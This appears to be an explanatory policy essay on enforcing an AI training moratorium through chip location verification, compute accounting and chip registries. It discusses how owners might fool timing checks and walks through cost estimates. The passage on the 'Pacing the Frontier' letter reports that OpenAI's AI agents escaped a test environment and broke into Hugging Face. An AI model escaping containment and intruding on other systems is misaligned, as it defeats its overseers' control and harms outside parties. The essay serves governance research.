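# On-chip governance and chip location verification as ways to enforce an AI training moratorium

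## The enforcement objection and what a verifier would need to know

On-chip governance uses functions in computer chips, or in hardware attached to them, to check or enforce rules on how the chips' owners use them. Researchers call these functions hardware-enabled mechanisms. The chips are AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors such as Nvidia's H100 that are built for the arithmetic of machine learning. AI companies install them by the thousand in data centres. The best-known mechanism is chip location verification, in which a chip exchanges signals with computers at known places so that a regulator can tell roughly where the chip is. Other mechanisms would record what a chip has computed or stop it when it reaches a limit.

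US lawmakers have taken up location verification mainly to support export controls. Using it to enforce a training moratorium, a temporary ban by agreement or law on training runs above a stated size, would be more demanding. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. A moratorium might therefore forbid anyone to use more than, say, 10^26 FLOP to train one model.

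### The objection

Proposals for such a ban became widely known in March 2023, when the non-profit Future of Life Institute published its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be "public and verifiable", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

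Many critics doubted that anyone could implement the pause. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who also opposed it on other grounds, said there was no realistic way to implement it without government enforcement, according to Fortune (2023). Urs Gasser, a professor at the Technical University of Munich, went further in an interview with TUM (2023), calling a global moratorium impossible to enforce.

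Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* gives the fullest early account of why a moratorium would be hard to enforce. It argues that the US government has neither the staff nor the technical means to check compliance, so it would have to rely on self-reporting. Companies and universities would certify that they were doing no prohibited work, and officials would struggle even to list who had to certify. Unless a whistleblower came forward, violations would be "nearly impossible to detect". Data and computing power also differ from nuclear materials in being easy to obtain and having many legitimate uses, whereas uranium and centrifuges are scarce, awkward to handle and useful for very little else.

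Steven Koonin, a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, has since made the point most sharply in *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026). He argues that the International Atomic Energy Agency can work because its inspectors have facilities to visit and materials to count. Even biological weapons programmes leave some traces, such as orders for suspicious DNA sequences or the vaccination of a country's own population before an attack. But a data centre that trains a language model differs from one that serves advertisements or models the weather "only in degree, not in kind", and a finished model is a file its owner can copy in seconds.

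Critics think states would have an overwhelming motive to cheat on a moratorium, which matters more if cheating can't be detected. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the US think tank R Street, called pauses "largely futile" because no major power will restrain itself while adversaries advance "either overtly or covertly". Nora Belrose, in the essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, expected states either to refuse a treaty or to sign it "while covertly continuing AI research". She also wrote that an illegal laboratory inside a pausing country could get around a purely national ban by renting training hardware remotely from a country that had not paused. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) argues that to monitor one another, states would probably need deep access to each other's models, datasets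 and proprietary code, which rivals would be unlikely to allow.

If this objection is right, a moratorium would bind only the honest. Koonin writes that compliance would be genuine and observable in democracies with open research and independent courts, but "voluntary and unverifiable" in authoritarian states. The same logic applies between companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* observes that the firms that care most about safety are the most likely to obey, so a badly enforced pause handicaps those firms and gains nothing.

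This argument is serious, and it relies heavily on the premise that cheating can't be detected. A government that expects to be caught within weeks faces a different choice from one that expects never to be caught, however much it wants the technology. Some of the critics' other objections would remain even if verification were perfect. Belrose, for example, argues that even an enforceable global pause would do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Better chips would not reduce that risk and could increase it.

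### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI laboratories described the same problem in a short statement entitled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it a few days later. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

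The blogger thezvi reprints the full letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Its signatories believe that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks "the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

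They do not ask for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted only the option of a pause, with support from a third party. The timing was partly due to an accident that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier, in which its own AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

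The letter does not mention chips or verification, though one signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wrote separately of the need for "credible, verifiable international coordination". The letter shows that well-informed people think coordination may become necessary, but it also acknowledges, as critics argue, that the means to coordinate do not yet exist. Whether anyone can build them is a technical question that the signatures do not help answer.

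### Detecting, proving and compelling

Critics use "unenforceable" to describe several different failures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a "Compute Pause Button", separates writing rules, enforcing them, and verifying compliance. It compares this to taxation, where a code defines what people owe, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. The enforcement objection is easier to assess if we instead separate detecting a violation, proving it, and compelling the violator to stop.

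Detection means noticing that someone has probably broken the ban. The evidence can come from spies, satellite images, electricity records or an unhappy employee, and it only has to convince the monitoring party. Brookings claims that violations would be nearly impossible to detect in this sense.

Evidence of a violation has to persuade others, including governments that are reluctant to accept it. An intelligence agency that shows its evidence may lose its source, and the accused state can always claim that the data centre was doing something else, such as weather forecasting. A state that has complied may want to prove it without opening its most valuable software to a rival. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* accounts for this by defining verification as the ability of one party to attest to another's actions, in this case claims about AI development, without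 compromising the security of the system or its owner's secrets. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are appealing largely because a chip could give a narrow, signed answer, for instance that it took no part in any training run above the limit. Neither side would then need the deep access that McBride and Thierer expect rivals to refuse.

Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish proactive enforcement, such as a chip that will not run past a cap, from reactive enforcement, such as fines or the seizure of illicit chips. Hardware can contribute to proactive enforcement. But if a government openly renounces the moratorium and works to strip the limits out of its chips, the only way left to compel it to stop is pressure from other governments, which chip design cannot provide. Detection is still useful because early warning gives other governments time to respond. It also weakens the argument that honest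 parties would fall behind without knowing it.

### How large a banned run would be

How hard it is to hide a training run depends on how much hardware it needs, and a short calculation gives the scale. The number of chips is the total computation divided by what one chip gets through in the time available:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a real run achieves. Chips lose the rest mostly to delays in getting data from memory or from other chips. An H100-class chip has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation it performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then need 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips running continuously.

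These inputs are all assumptions, and some could change the answer considerably. The peak speed is for the 16-bit number format common in training. A run that could use 8-bit numbers throughout would be about twice as fast per chip, so it would need only about 14,500 chips. With 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, it would need nearly 39,000. Chips newer than the H100 are faster, so a run would need fewer of them. A cheat who trained for a full year would need only about 7,900 H100-class chips. The calculation also leaves out the smaller experiments that normally come before a large run.

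These figures weaken part of the objection. Computing power may be easy to get in small amounts, but 2.9 million chip-days is about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Few customers could place such an order without being noticed. Koonin's own example is a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on a rented cluster. If its developer used 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the common rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a sixteenth of the run above, or 1,800 chips for 100 days. His argument is strongest for runs of that size. Enforcement may well have a "breakdown point" below which runs are too small to police, as Koopmanschap and Barten suggest in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

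However, a verifier could not identify a violation from a data centre's size alone. At 700 watts per chip, a site with 29,000 H100s would draw about 20 megawatts. It would be easy to notice but would look much like any other large data centre. Koonin is right about this, so a verifier has to detect the chips and also learn what they are doing.

The choice of threshold also matters. Brookings asked what metric could define a "large" system without creating loopholes, and the usual answer is total FLOP, which can be counted. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that regulatory proposals sometimes limit a cluster's speed instead, for example to 10^20 FLOP per second. The 29,000 chips in the example have a combined peak of 2.9 × 10^19, less than a third of that limit, so a rule covering only clusters above 10^20 would miss them. Any fixed limit would also become outdated, because better algorithms steadily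 reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts revise the limit regularly.

### What a verifier must know

To be confident that nobody has secretly done a 10^26 FLOP training run, a verifier has to establish that every large group of chips it knows about was used for something else, and that no other large groups exist. This leads to four requirements.

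A verifier would need to know how many chips exist. Even a perfect record of 100,000 declared chips would be of little use if another 29,000 were missing from it. The number of chips produced but not accounted for sets an upper bound on the size of any hidden training run, and the verifier has to assume that all of them are being used for one. Production is a good place to start counting because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Smuggling makes chips harder to count further down the supply chain.

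A verifier would need to know where chips are, both to identify which government's obligations apply to them and to know which sites to inspect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to AI development, sets out the options in its *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. If states agreed to let them in, inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras almost immediately, with present technology. Remote location checks would need less access but better protection against tampering. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than buildings, since many data centres train no AI and the chip supply chain has few points to monitor.

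A verifier would need to know what the chips have computed, because a chip can be where its owner declared it and still take part in a banned run. Most chips that can run a model can also train one, so the verifier would have to check any claim that they are used only for inference. MIRI lists several ways to do this: data centres could log their chips' activity for later audit, verifiers could re-run a sample of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust, and outside instruments could classify the work by its power draw and network traffic. A developer might also split one run among many small sites to avoid notice, so the verifier would have to add up records from all of them.

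A verifier may not be able to trust a chip's reports, because the chip's owner may be the party under suspicion and, having physical possession of the chip, can tamper with it. Chip designers already have partial answers to this problem, developed for ordinary computer security. An owner who could replace a chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls its hardware, could make the chip report anything. The defence starts from a root of trust, a part of the chip that holds a secret key and on which its other security checks depend. In a typical design, the root of trust checks at start-up that the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. A verifier can then send the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key, often together with a fingerprint of the software it is running. This signed statement is called an attestation. The manufacturer's records let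 the verifier confirm that the signature belongs to that particular chip, and the random number prevents the owner from replaying an old reply.

A trusted execution environment keeps code and data in a protected area of the processor that is meant to be safe even from the machine's owner. MIRI gives Nvidia's Confidential Computing and Apple's Secure Enclave as existing examples.

All of this depends on the secret key staying secret. MIRI warns that current chip security is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and using it to fake the chip's location. An attacker with the key could also sign false usage records. A moratorium between major powers would face well-resourced attackers. Experts disagree widely about whether hardware can be made good enough. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars,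 for a system in production at scale, to "total impossibility".

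## Locating a chip by timing its replies

Delay-based location verification checks where a chip is without relying on its owner's word. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a few thousandths of a second must be fairly close to the server.

Cloud computing researchers had already worked on the idea as a way to catch providers that moved customers' data abroad to save money. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), applied it to AI chips, mainly to catch smugglers. A later, unsigned document with the same title drew on interviews with seven professors to turn the proposal into a working procedure.

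### Challenge and reply

Some preparation comes first. Each chip needs a secret key for attestation. The verifier rents servers in suitable data centres. The chip's owner then has to let their messages through the firewall, which would normally block them. IAPS thinks that this needs no new hardware, because Nvidia's and AMD's chips already contain security modules that a firmware update could probably adapt. Each check then has five steps:

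1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and records the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark records when the reply arrives, checks the signature, and subtracts an allowance for the time the chip spent signing.
4. The landmark converts the remaining time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. The verifier compares that distance with the place where the owner has approval to keep the chip.

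Because the number is new each time, a smuggler cannot have the chip sign answers in advance, store them on a cheap computer next to the landmark, and ship the chip elsewhere.

Most AI chips cannot run the exchange themselves, so the server's ordinary processor (its CPU) relays the messages. The unsigned document requires the CPU only to relay signatures, never to produce them. Otherwise the landmark would be timing the CPU, and the AI chip could be somewhere else. A smuggler gains nothing by putting a relaying CPU near the landmark, because the CPU still has to wait for the distant chip to sign.

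The landmark can do all the timing on its own clock, so the owner cannot tamper with the clock. It typically sends about 20 challenges in a row and keeps the fastest reply, because congestion can only add delay. The unsigned document also proposes that verifiers repeat the whole check over hours or days before they accuse anyone.

### From time to distance

The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so the chip can be no further away than half the journey time allows:

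distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Light in an optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds 100 km to the upper bound on the chip's distance.

Suppose an owner declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in Singapore receives the chip's reply 8 ms after sending a challenge. If signing takes negligible time and signals travel through fibre at about 200,000 km per second, the chip is within 200,000 × 0.008 ÷ 2 = 800 km of Singapore. A more cautious verifier might allow for a link faster than fibre and use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, which gives a bound of 1,200 km. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so both calculations exclude it.

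The reply does not prove that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, because an 800 km circle around Singapore also includes much of Sumatra and the far south of Thailand. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, and a signal in a straight fibre would make the round trip in 3 ms. If the chip is there, the other 5 ms must come from indirect cables, congestion or work inside the server. More landmarks would narrow the area, because the chip has to lie inside every landmark's circle. For example, if a landmark in Bangkok got a reply in 14 ms, the chip would also have to be within 1,400 km of Bangkok, which would rule out southern Sumatra.

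To allow safely for processing time, a verifier should subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could sign, or nothing. Subtracting 2 ms for a signature that the chip can produce in 0.5 ms makes the bound 150 km too small, and an owner could exploit the difference.

IAPS illustrates the method with measured internet delays. In its hypothetical example, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A signal takes 4.665 ms each way, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka, so it is implausible that the chip is in China. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 ms, and the chip could be anywhere within 4,848 km of Osaka. That delay is too long to rule out China, and IAPS would treat it as grounds for an investigation, although it does not prove that the chip is there.

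The choice of speed affects how many honest owners fail the check. Hainan is 2,000 km from the landmark, so a verifier using fibre speed can clear any chip that replies within 20 ms. At vacuum speed the limit falls to 13.3 ms, so a chip in Kuala Lumpur with a poor connection and a 15 ms reply would fail. IAPS tried the vacuum figure on real delays and thought verifiers might fail to clear nearby chips more than half the time.

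The timing must be much tighter near a restricted country's border. Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. Even with a landmark in Gdańsk, a verifier could exclude Kaliningrad only if the reply came back in under 1 ms, including the time taken to sign it. In most of the world, which is far from any restricted country, IAPS expects a few landmarks per continent to be enough, and it puts the global total at several dozen at most. East Asia, parts of South-East Asia and Eastern Europe need many more per country.

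### Estimating a location instead of bounding it

The formula can rule out locations, but a verifier needs more than the formula to work out where a chip is, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki to cover a distance of about 7,500 km. It also found that messages between Seoul and Shanghai took slightly longer on average than messages between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

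Timing the delays between landmarks can partly correct for this. The distances between landmarks are known, so these measurements show how far away a computer with a given delay usually is. The unsigned document favours a method that draws a curve above about 95% of these observations and takes the curve as the likely maximum distance for each delay. This works fairly well with enough landmarks. The document cites experiments that located computers to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

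These estimates are tighter than the physical bound but less certain, because about one honest measurement in twenty falls outside the curve. According to IAPS, delay-based methods are usually accurate to between 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the technique, and detecting large clusters would be impractical without accuracy of a few kilometres. A verifier could therefore establish that the 29,000 chips needed for a 10^26 FLOP run were all near Singapore, but not whether they were in one building or thirty. IAPS raises the possibility that many landmarks around a site could eventually allow checks on a single data centre.

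### What an owner can do to the timing

A chip's owner can delay a reply by holding it back or sending it on a roundabout route. If the owner of the chip in Kuala Lumpur adds 20 ms, the fibre bound grows from 800 to 2,800 km and the verifier can no longer exclude Hainan. But delay never makes a chip appear closer to the landmark than it is, so a smuggler cannot use it to make a chip in Hainan appear to be in Malaysia. A virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a computer's internet address, only adds to the delay.

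An owner might still create doubt by slowing every reply so that the circle covers both the approved country and the forbidden one, then blaming a bad connection. IAPS proposes setting a fixed time limit and counting any chip that misses it as unverified. The owner then has to fix or explain the connection, and the verifier doesn't have to prove bad faith.

Systems that estimate a location are easier to fool with delay than systems that only set a bound. An owner can push the estimate towards a chosen place by slowing replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which attackers moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

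Making replies faster is harder but more useful to a cheat. One way is to lease dark fibre, optical cable that carries no public traffic and so avoids congestion and detours. IAPS estimates that a dark fibre between Kaliningrad and Gdańsk would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which is little for a company with a cluster of AI chips to hide. Brass and Aarne regard this as a serious weakness, and it is one for calibrated estimates. For example, if messages in a region usually travel 1.5 times the straight-line distance, a verifier using that ratio would estimate that an 8 ms reply came from about 530 km away, but a chip with a straight private fibre could be 800 km away.

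However, light travels no faster in a leased fibre than in any other ordinary fibre, so dark fibre cannot beat the physical bound of 800 km. Beating that bound would take a different kind of link, such as radio or a laser. If a signal travelled in a straight line from Hainan to Singapore at the speed of light in a vacuum, the round trip would take 13.3 ms, and a verifier using the 20 ms limit would wrongly clear the chip. IAPS doubts that this is practical, because converting the signal between fibre and radio or laser at each end takes time. If it became a threat, the verifier could base the limit on the speed of light in a vacuum and accept more false alarms. For high-stakes checks, I expect the verifier to set that stricter limit from the start and build enough landmarks for honest owners to meet it.

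A compromised landmark can do more damage than any route, because whoever controls it can report whatever times they like. A hacked server in Singapore could report a reply time of 8 ms for a chip in Shanghai, making the chip seem close to Singapore. IAPS cites research in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a computer's estimated location by about 700 km. Verifiers can defend against this by using many landmarks under different operators and combining the results with a method that stays accurate when a few are false.

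The physical security of landmarks matters more for a moratorium than for export controls. A verifier can show that a chip is outside China using landmarks in friendly countries. To confirm where chips are within China or the United States, it would want landmarks inside both, where the host government could get physical access to them. IAPS raises this concern about China's army, and under a treaty each side would probably raise it about the other.

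A stolen key would defeat all of these checks. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel therefore propose identifying chips by hardware fingerprints instead.

IAPS concludes that even the best delay-based methods would not reliably locate every chip held by a capable adversary. It still expects them to deter companies that fear being caught, because such a company would have to keep its false timings consistent all the time. The hardest setting is one where the adversary has large resources and does not mind being discovered, and IAPS gives treaty verification as an example.

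### GPS and the owner's own report

Timing locates a chip less precisely than satellite navigation, which is accurate to a few metres, but it gives the chip's owner less control over the evidence. The table compares the main alternatives, with IAPS's figures for precision and for the cost of faking a location.

| Method | Source of the location | Precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's declaration | The owner states an address | Exact, if true | The statement contains no proof |
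| GPS | The device works out its position from satellite signals and reports it | About 3 to 100 m | Researchers faked signals with about $200 of equipment; reception indoors is poor |
| Network and radio clues | The verifier matches internet addresses, Wi-Fi networks or mobile masts to known places | About 50 to 500 m in good conditions | A researcher faked a location for under $120 |
| Timed replies | Landmarks measure the delay | About 10 to 1,000 km | Low precision; needs trusted landmarks |

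Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and receivers have trouble telling false signals from true ones. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments registering anything wrong. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that satellite signals also often cannot get through the walls of data centres.

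Satellite positioning may still be a useful supplement. Europe's Galileo system offers authenticated signals, which are harder to forge. The unsigned document suggests using them for data centres near borders, where timing is weakest. The owner would have to install an antenna.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which systems in a data centre keep checking that nearby systems are still there. A thief who took a few servers would set off an alarm. But the check shows only that the machines are together, so an owner who moved the entire installation would pass.

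In an interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise discussed a broader comparison, *Tracking AI Chips*, which he wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The report assesses whether physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software, and several ways of locating chips remotely are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. GPS and network clues both failed on security.

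### What it would cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It estimated that each landmark would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, but called these figures extremely tentative. At those rates, running fifty landmarks would cost $100,000 to $325,000 a year.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives a much higher estimate, with firmware development at under $1 million and the landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It credits both numbers to Brass and Aarne, but their 2024 study contains only the lower estimate for the whole system. At the 2024 study's rates, $2.5 million a year would pay for at least 380 landmarks, so the higher range implies either a much denser network or costs, such as staff, that the earlier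 estimate left out. A dense network is plausible if the verifier wants to locate chips to within 100 km, since one experiment used 450 landmarks in the United States alone.

Landmarks would cost little compared with the training runs they would help police. Renting chips for a single 10^26 FLOP run costs about $140 million, more than ten times the upper estimate for a year of landmarks. Investigating chips that fail the check, many of them for innocent reasons, may cost more than the landmarks themselves.

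CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips each method would be expected to detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not beat timed replies in any scenario. CSET's *Export Controls* page summarises the conclusion as a timing system plus a small number of physical inspections.

The result is hard to dismiss because it holds across so many scenarios, but it concerns export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers those controls, wants as many good leads as it can get for its budget. A moratorium's verifier would care more about whether one large group of chips had escaped notice, and might pay for inspections that look expensive per chip found. Inspectors can also examine what a site is doing, which landmarks cannot measure.

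### The H100 prototype and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Avellar and Grunewald report a successful prototype, which they call rudimentary, on Nvidia's H100. It is good evidence that a chip of that generation can sign and answer a challenge fast enough to be useful, but much weaker evidence about how well a full network would work against an owner determined to deceive it.

Nvidia has since taken up the idea. In December 2025 it confirmed that it was developing Fleet Intelligence, software that lets data-centre operators monitor all their AI chips. The customer installs a program that collects readings from the chips to track their condition, integrity and inventory. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the software can also estimate a chip's location from delays in communication with servers that Nvidia runs. It relies on the chips'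 confidential-computing functions.

Nvidia planned to offer the location feature on its Blackwell chips first and was looking at ways to support the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the Ampere generation before that. At the time, Nvidia had shown the feature only in private and had not said when or whether it would release it. Avellar and Grunewald still described the technology as under development in September 2026.

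The software is of limited value for enforcement because it is optional, so smugglers can leave it out. Honest companies can still install it to show customers or regulators that their chips are where they should be. If most owners did so, investigators could have fewer chips left to check. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made a similar case for location checks in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling China new bill*. He said that BIS "has no idea which chips they should be targeting" once they are overseas, and that even knowing which country each chip was in would let the agency sort chips by how likely they were to have been smuggled.

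Governments can also make such checks a condition of sale. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* reports that BIS has done so for one type of authorisation, which requires applicants to be able to verify that chips have not left the approved country. BIS named delay-based verification as a possible way to comply. The proposed Chip Security Act would go further and require location verification for exported AI chips.

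Deciding who runs the landmarks may be as hard as designing them. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a backdoor into Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that delay-based checks need no backdoor, but that Nvidia still worries about losing foreign customers' trust. A moratorium that covered China could hardly depend on timings that only an American company could see. Its members would need to run the landmarks jointly, or run separate networks and compare the results.

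### Chips that do not answer

Timing can locate a chip only while it is installed, switched on and connected to a network, so the method gives no warning while a smuggler diverts a shipment or keeps it in a warehouse. It also cannot locate a chip after the owner disconnects it. A training run needs fast links between its own chips, but it can do without the internet once the data is on site.

A missing reply can itself be evidence if the verifier knows which chips should answer. Owners could be required to report sales, repairs and scrapped chips, as the unsigned document proposes, and to explain any other absence. Ordinary failures should be few. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, whose operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a declared stock of 100,000 would lose about 450 chips a year to faults, so 29,000 going silent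 together would stand out. Power cuts, bankruptcies and network faults could also stop chips from replying, but an inspector could check for these.

The verifier would know that the chips were missing but not where they were. It would also get no replies from chips it never knew about or chips built without the feature. The unsigned document leaves out chips that restricted countries design and make themselves, which a moratorium would also have to cover.

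Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal what it is being used for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article also claims that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, which is less persuasive now that Nvidia is building a version of it. But its point about use still holds, and it is a bigger problem for a moratorium than for export controls, because a developer can break a training ban without moving any chips, while a smuggler has to move them to a forbidden place.

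## Accounting for undeclared chips

An undeclared chip is one that the verifier does not know of or cannot find, so the verifier cannot check its location or usage records. Someone with enough of these chips could train a banned model even if every declared chip reported accurately. Licensing partly reduces this problem, but only for chips that the manufacturer built to stop working without a regularly renewed licence.

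The usual remedy is a chip registry, which lists chips by serial number with their owners and approved locations. A registry gives less protection when more chips are missing from it.

### How complete the count must be

*AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the H100's peak speed counts as two. According to Epoch AI, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 0.15% of that total, or 29,000 H100-equivalents, could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days.

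A registry that covered 99% of the stock would therefore leave out 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for almost seven such runs. To rule out even one run by counting alone, a verifier would have to account for more than 99.85% of the stock. The required share rises as sales grow. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, after which 29,000 would be less than 0.07% of the total sold. A higher threshold would lower the required share, since a 10^27 FLOP run in the same 100 days would need 290,000 chips.

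Outsiders cannot count chips precisely. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip shipments from the company's revenue and estimated prices. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error in its ownership data that had inflated the total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, about 34 times the size of the example cluster. A verifier with access to manufacturers' sales records would get a much more accurate count.

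Most of the stock is also easy to find. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. A government could require these five companies to report what they have. The remaining 29%, about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, is spread among cloud companies, AI developers, Chinese firms and many smaller owners.

### From the factory to the registry

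Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe two ways to get the starting count that a chip registry needs. Owners can declare their chips and let inspectors check, or monitors can record chips as they leave the fabrication plant. Either way, the verifier must then track each chip until someone destroys it.

Factory records are the best source for counting new chips. Their weak point is the reported failure rate. A plant prints many copies of a chip's circuitry, called dies, on each silicon wafer, and some always turn out faulty. If a plant made a million dies in a year and reported that 25% failed when only 22% did, it could divert 30,000 working dies without leaving a gap in its accounts. Inspectors could guard against this by watching the plant destroy its rejects. They could also compare the count with deliveries of high-bandwidth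 memory, the stacked memory that most leading AI chips need.

Records get worse after the first sale. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but many pass through server builders, distributors and then a large number of small resellers. BIS holds licence applications and export filings, which show how many chips a company has received over time but not how many it still has. Only foreign data centres with a special standing approval must keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central registry of serial numbers and owners.

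Mandatory resale reports would help account for undeclared chips, but the people most likely to sell chips illegally are also the least likely to report it. Under current US rules, Nvidia and the server builders are generally not liable for what a reseller does unless they knew about it. Foreign resellers are liable, but US officials may need another government's help to get their records. An auditor can take a random sample of chips and compare their invoices, shipping documents and warehouse receipts. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low, since smugglers can forge documents and hide behind shell companies. Its main use is to confirm that US exporters are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

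### Checking that the chips are there

On-site inspectors can compare the serial numbers in a data centre with the registry. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective but expensive and invasive. An inspection can be useful even without a complete list, for example by revealing that a building is obviously too small for the chips its owner bought. But inspectors who visit only declared sites will not find a secret one. In Iraq, for example, the International Atomic Energy Agency's focus on inspecting facilities contributed to its failure to detect a clandestine nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

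Remote video is cheaper. Fixed cameras can watch the servers, or an auditor can direct an employee who carries a camera through the building. The main danger is that the company replaces the live video with AI-generated footage. Auditors can make this harder by using cameras that sign their footage, placing each camera in view of another, and asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular server. Avellar and Grunewald give both kinds of video check a medium rating.

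They rate random return requests as highly effective, although nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls. The verifier picks serial numbers from the registry and tells the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a chip with a false serial number.

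A modest number of requests can reveal a large diversion. If a fraction *f* of the chips on a list is missing and the verifier requests *n* chips at random, the chance of choosing at least one missing chip is:

probability = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a company has sold off 10% of its chips, a verifier needs 29 return requests for a 95% chance of asking for a chip the company cannot return. If it has sold 1%, the verifier needs about 300. If 29,000 of 20 million H100-class chips were missing, the verifier would need about 2,070 requests for the same chance of detecting a missing chip, which is manageable for a worldwide programme. Some honest owners would fail to return a chip because it had broken or been lost, so the verifier would have to investigate each failure. The verifier also cannot use return requests to find chips that were never registered.

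### The Super Micro case

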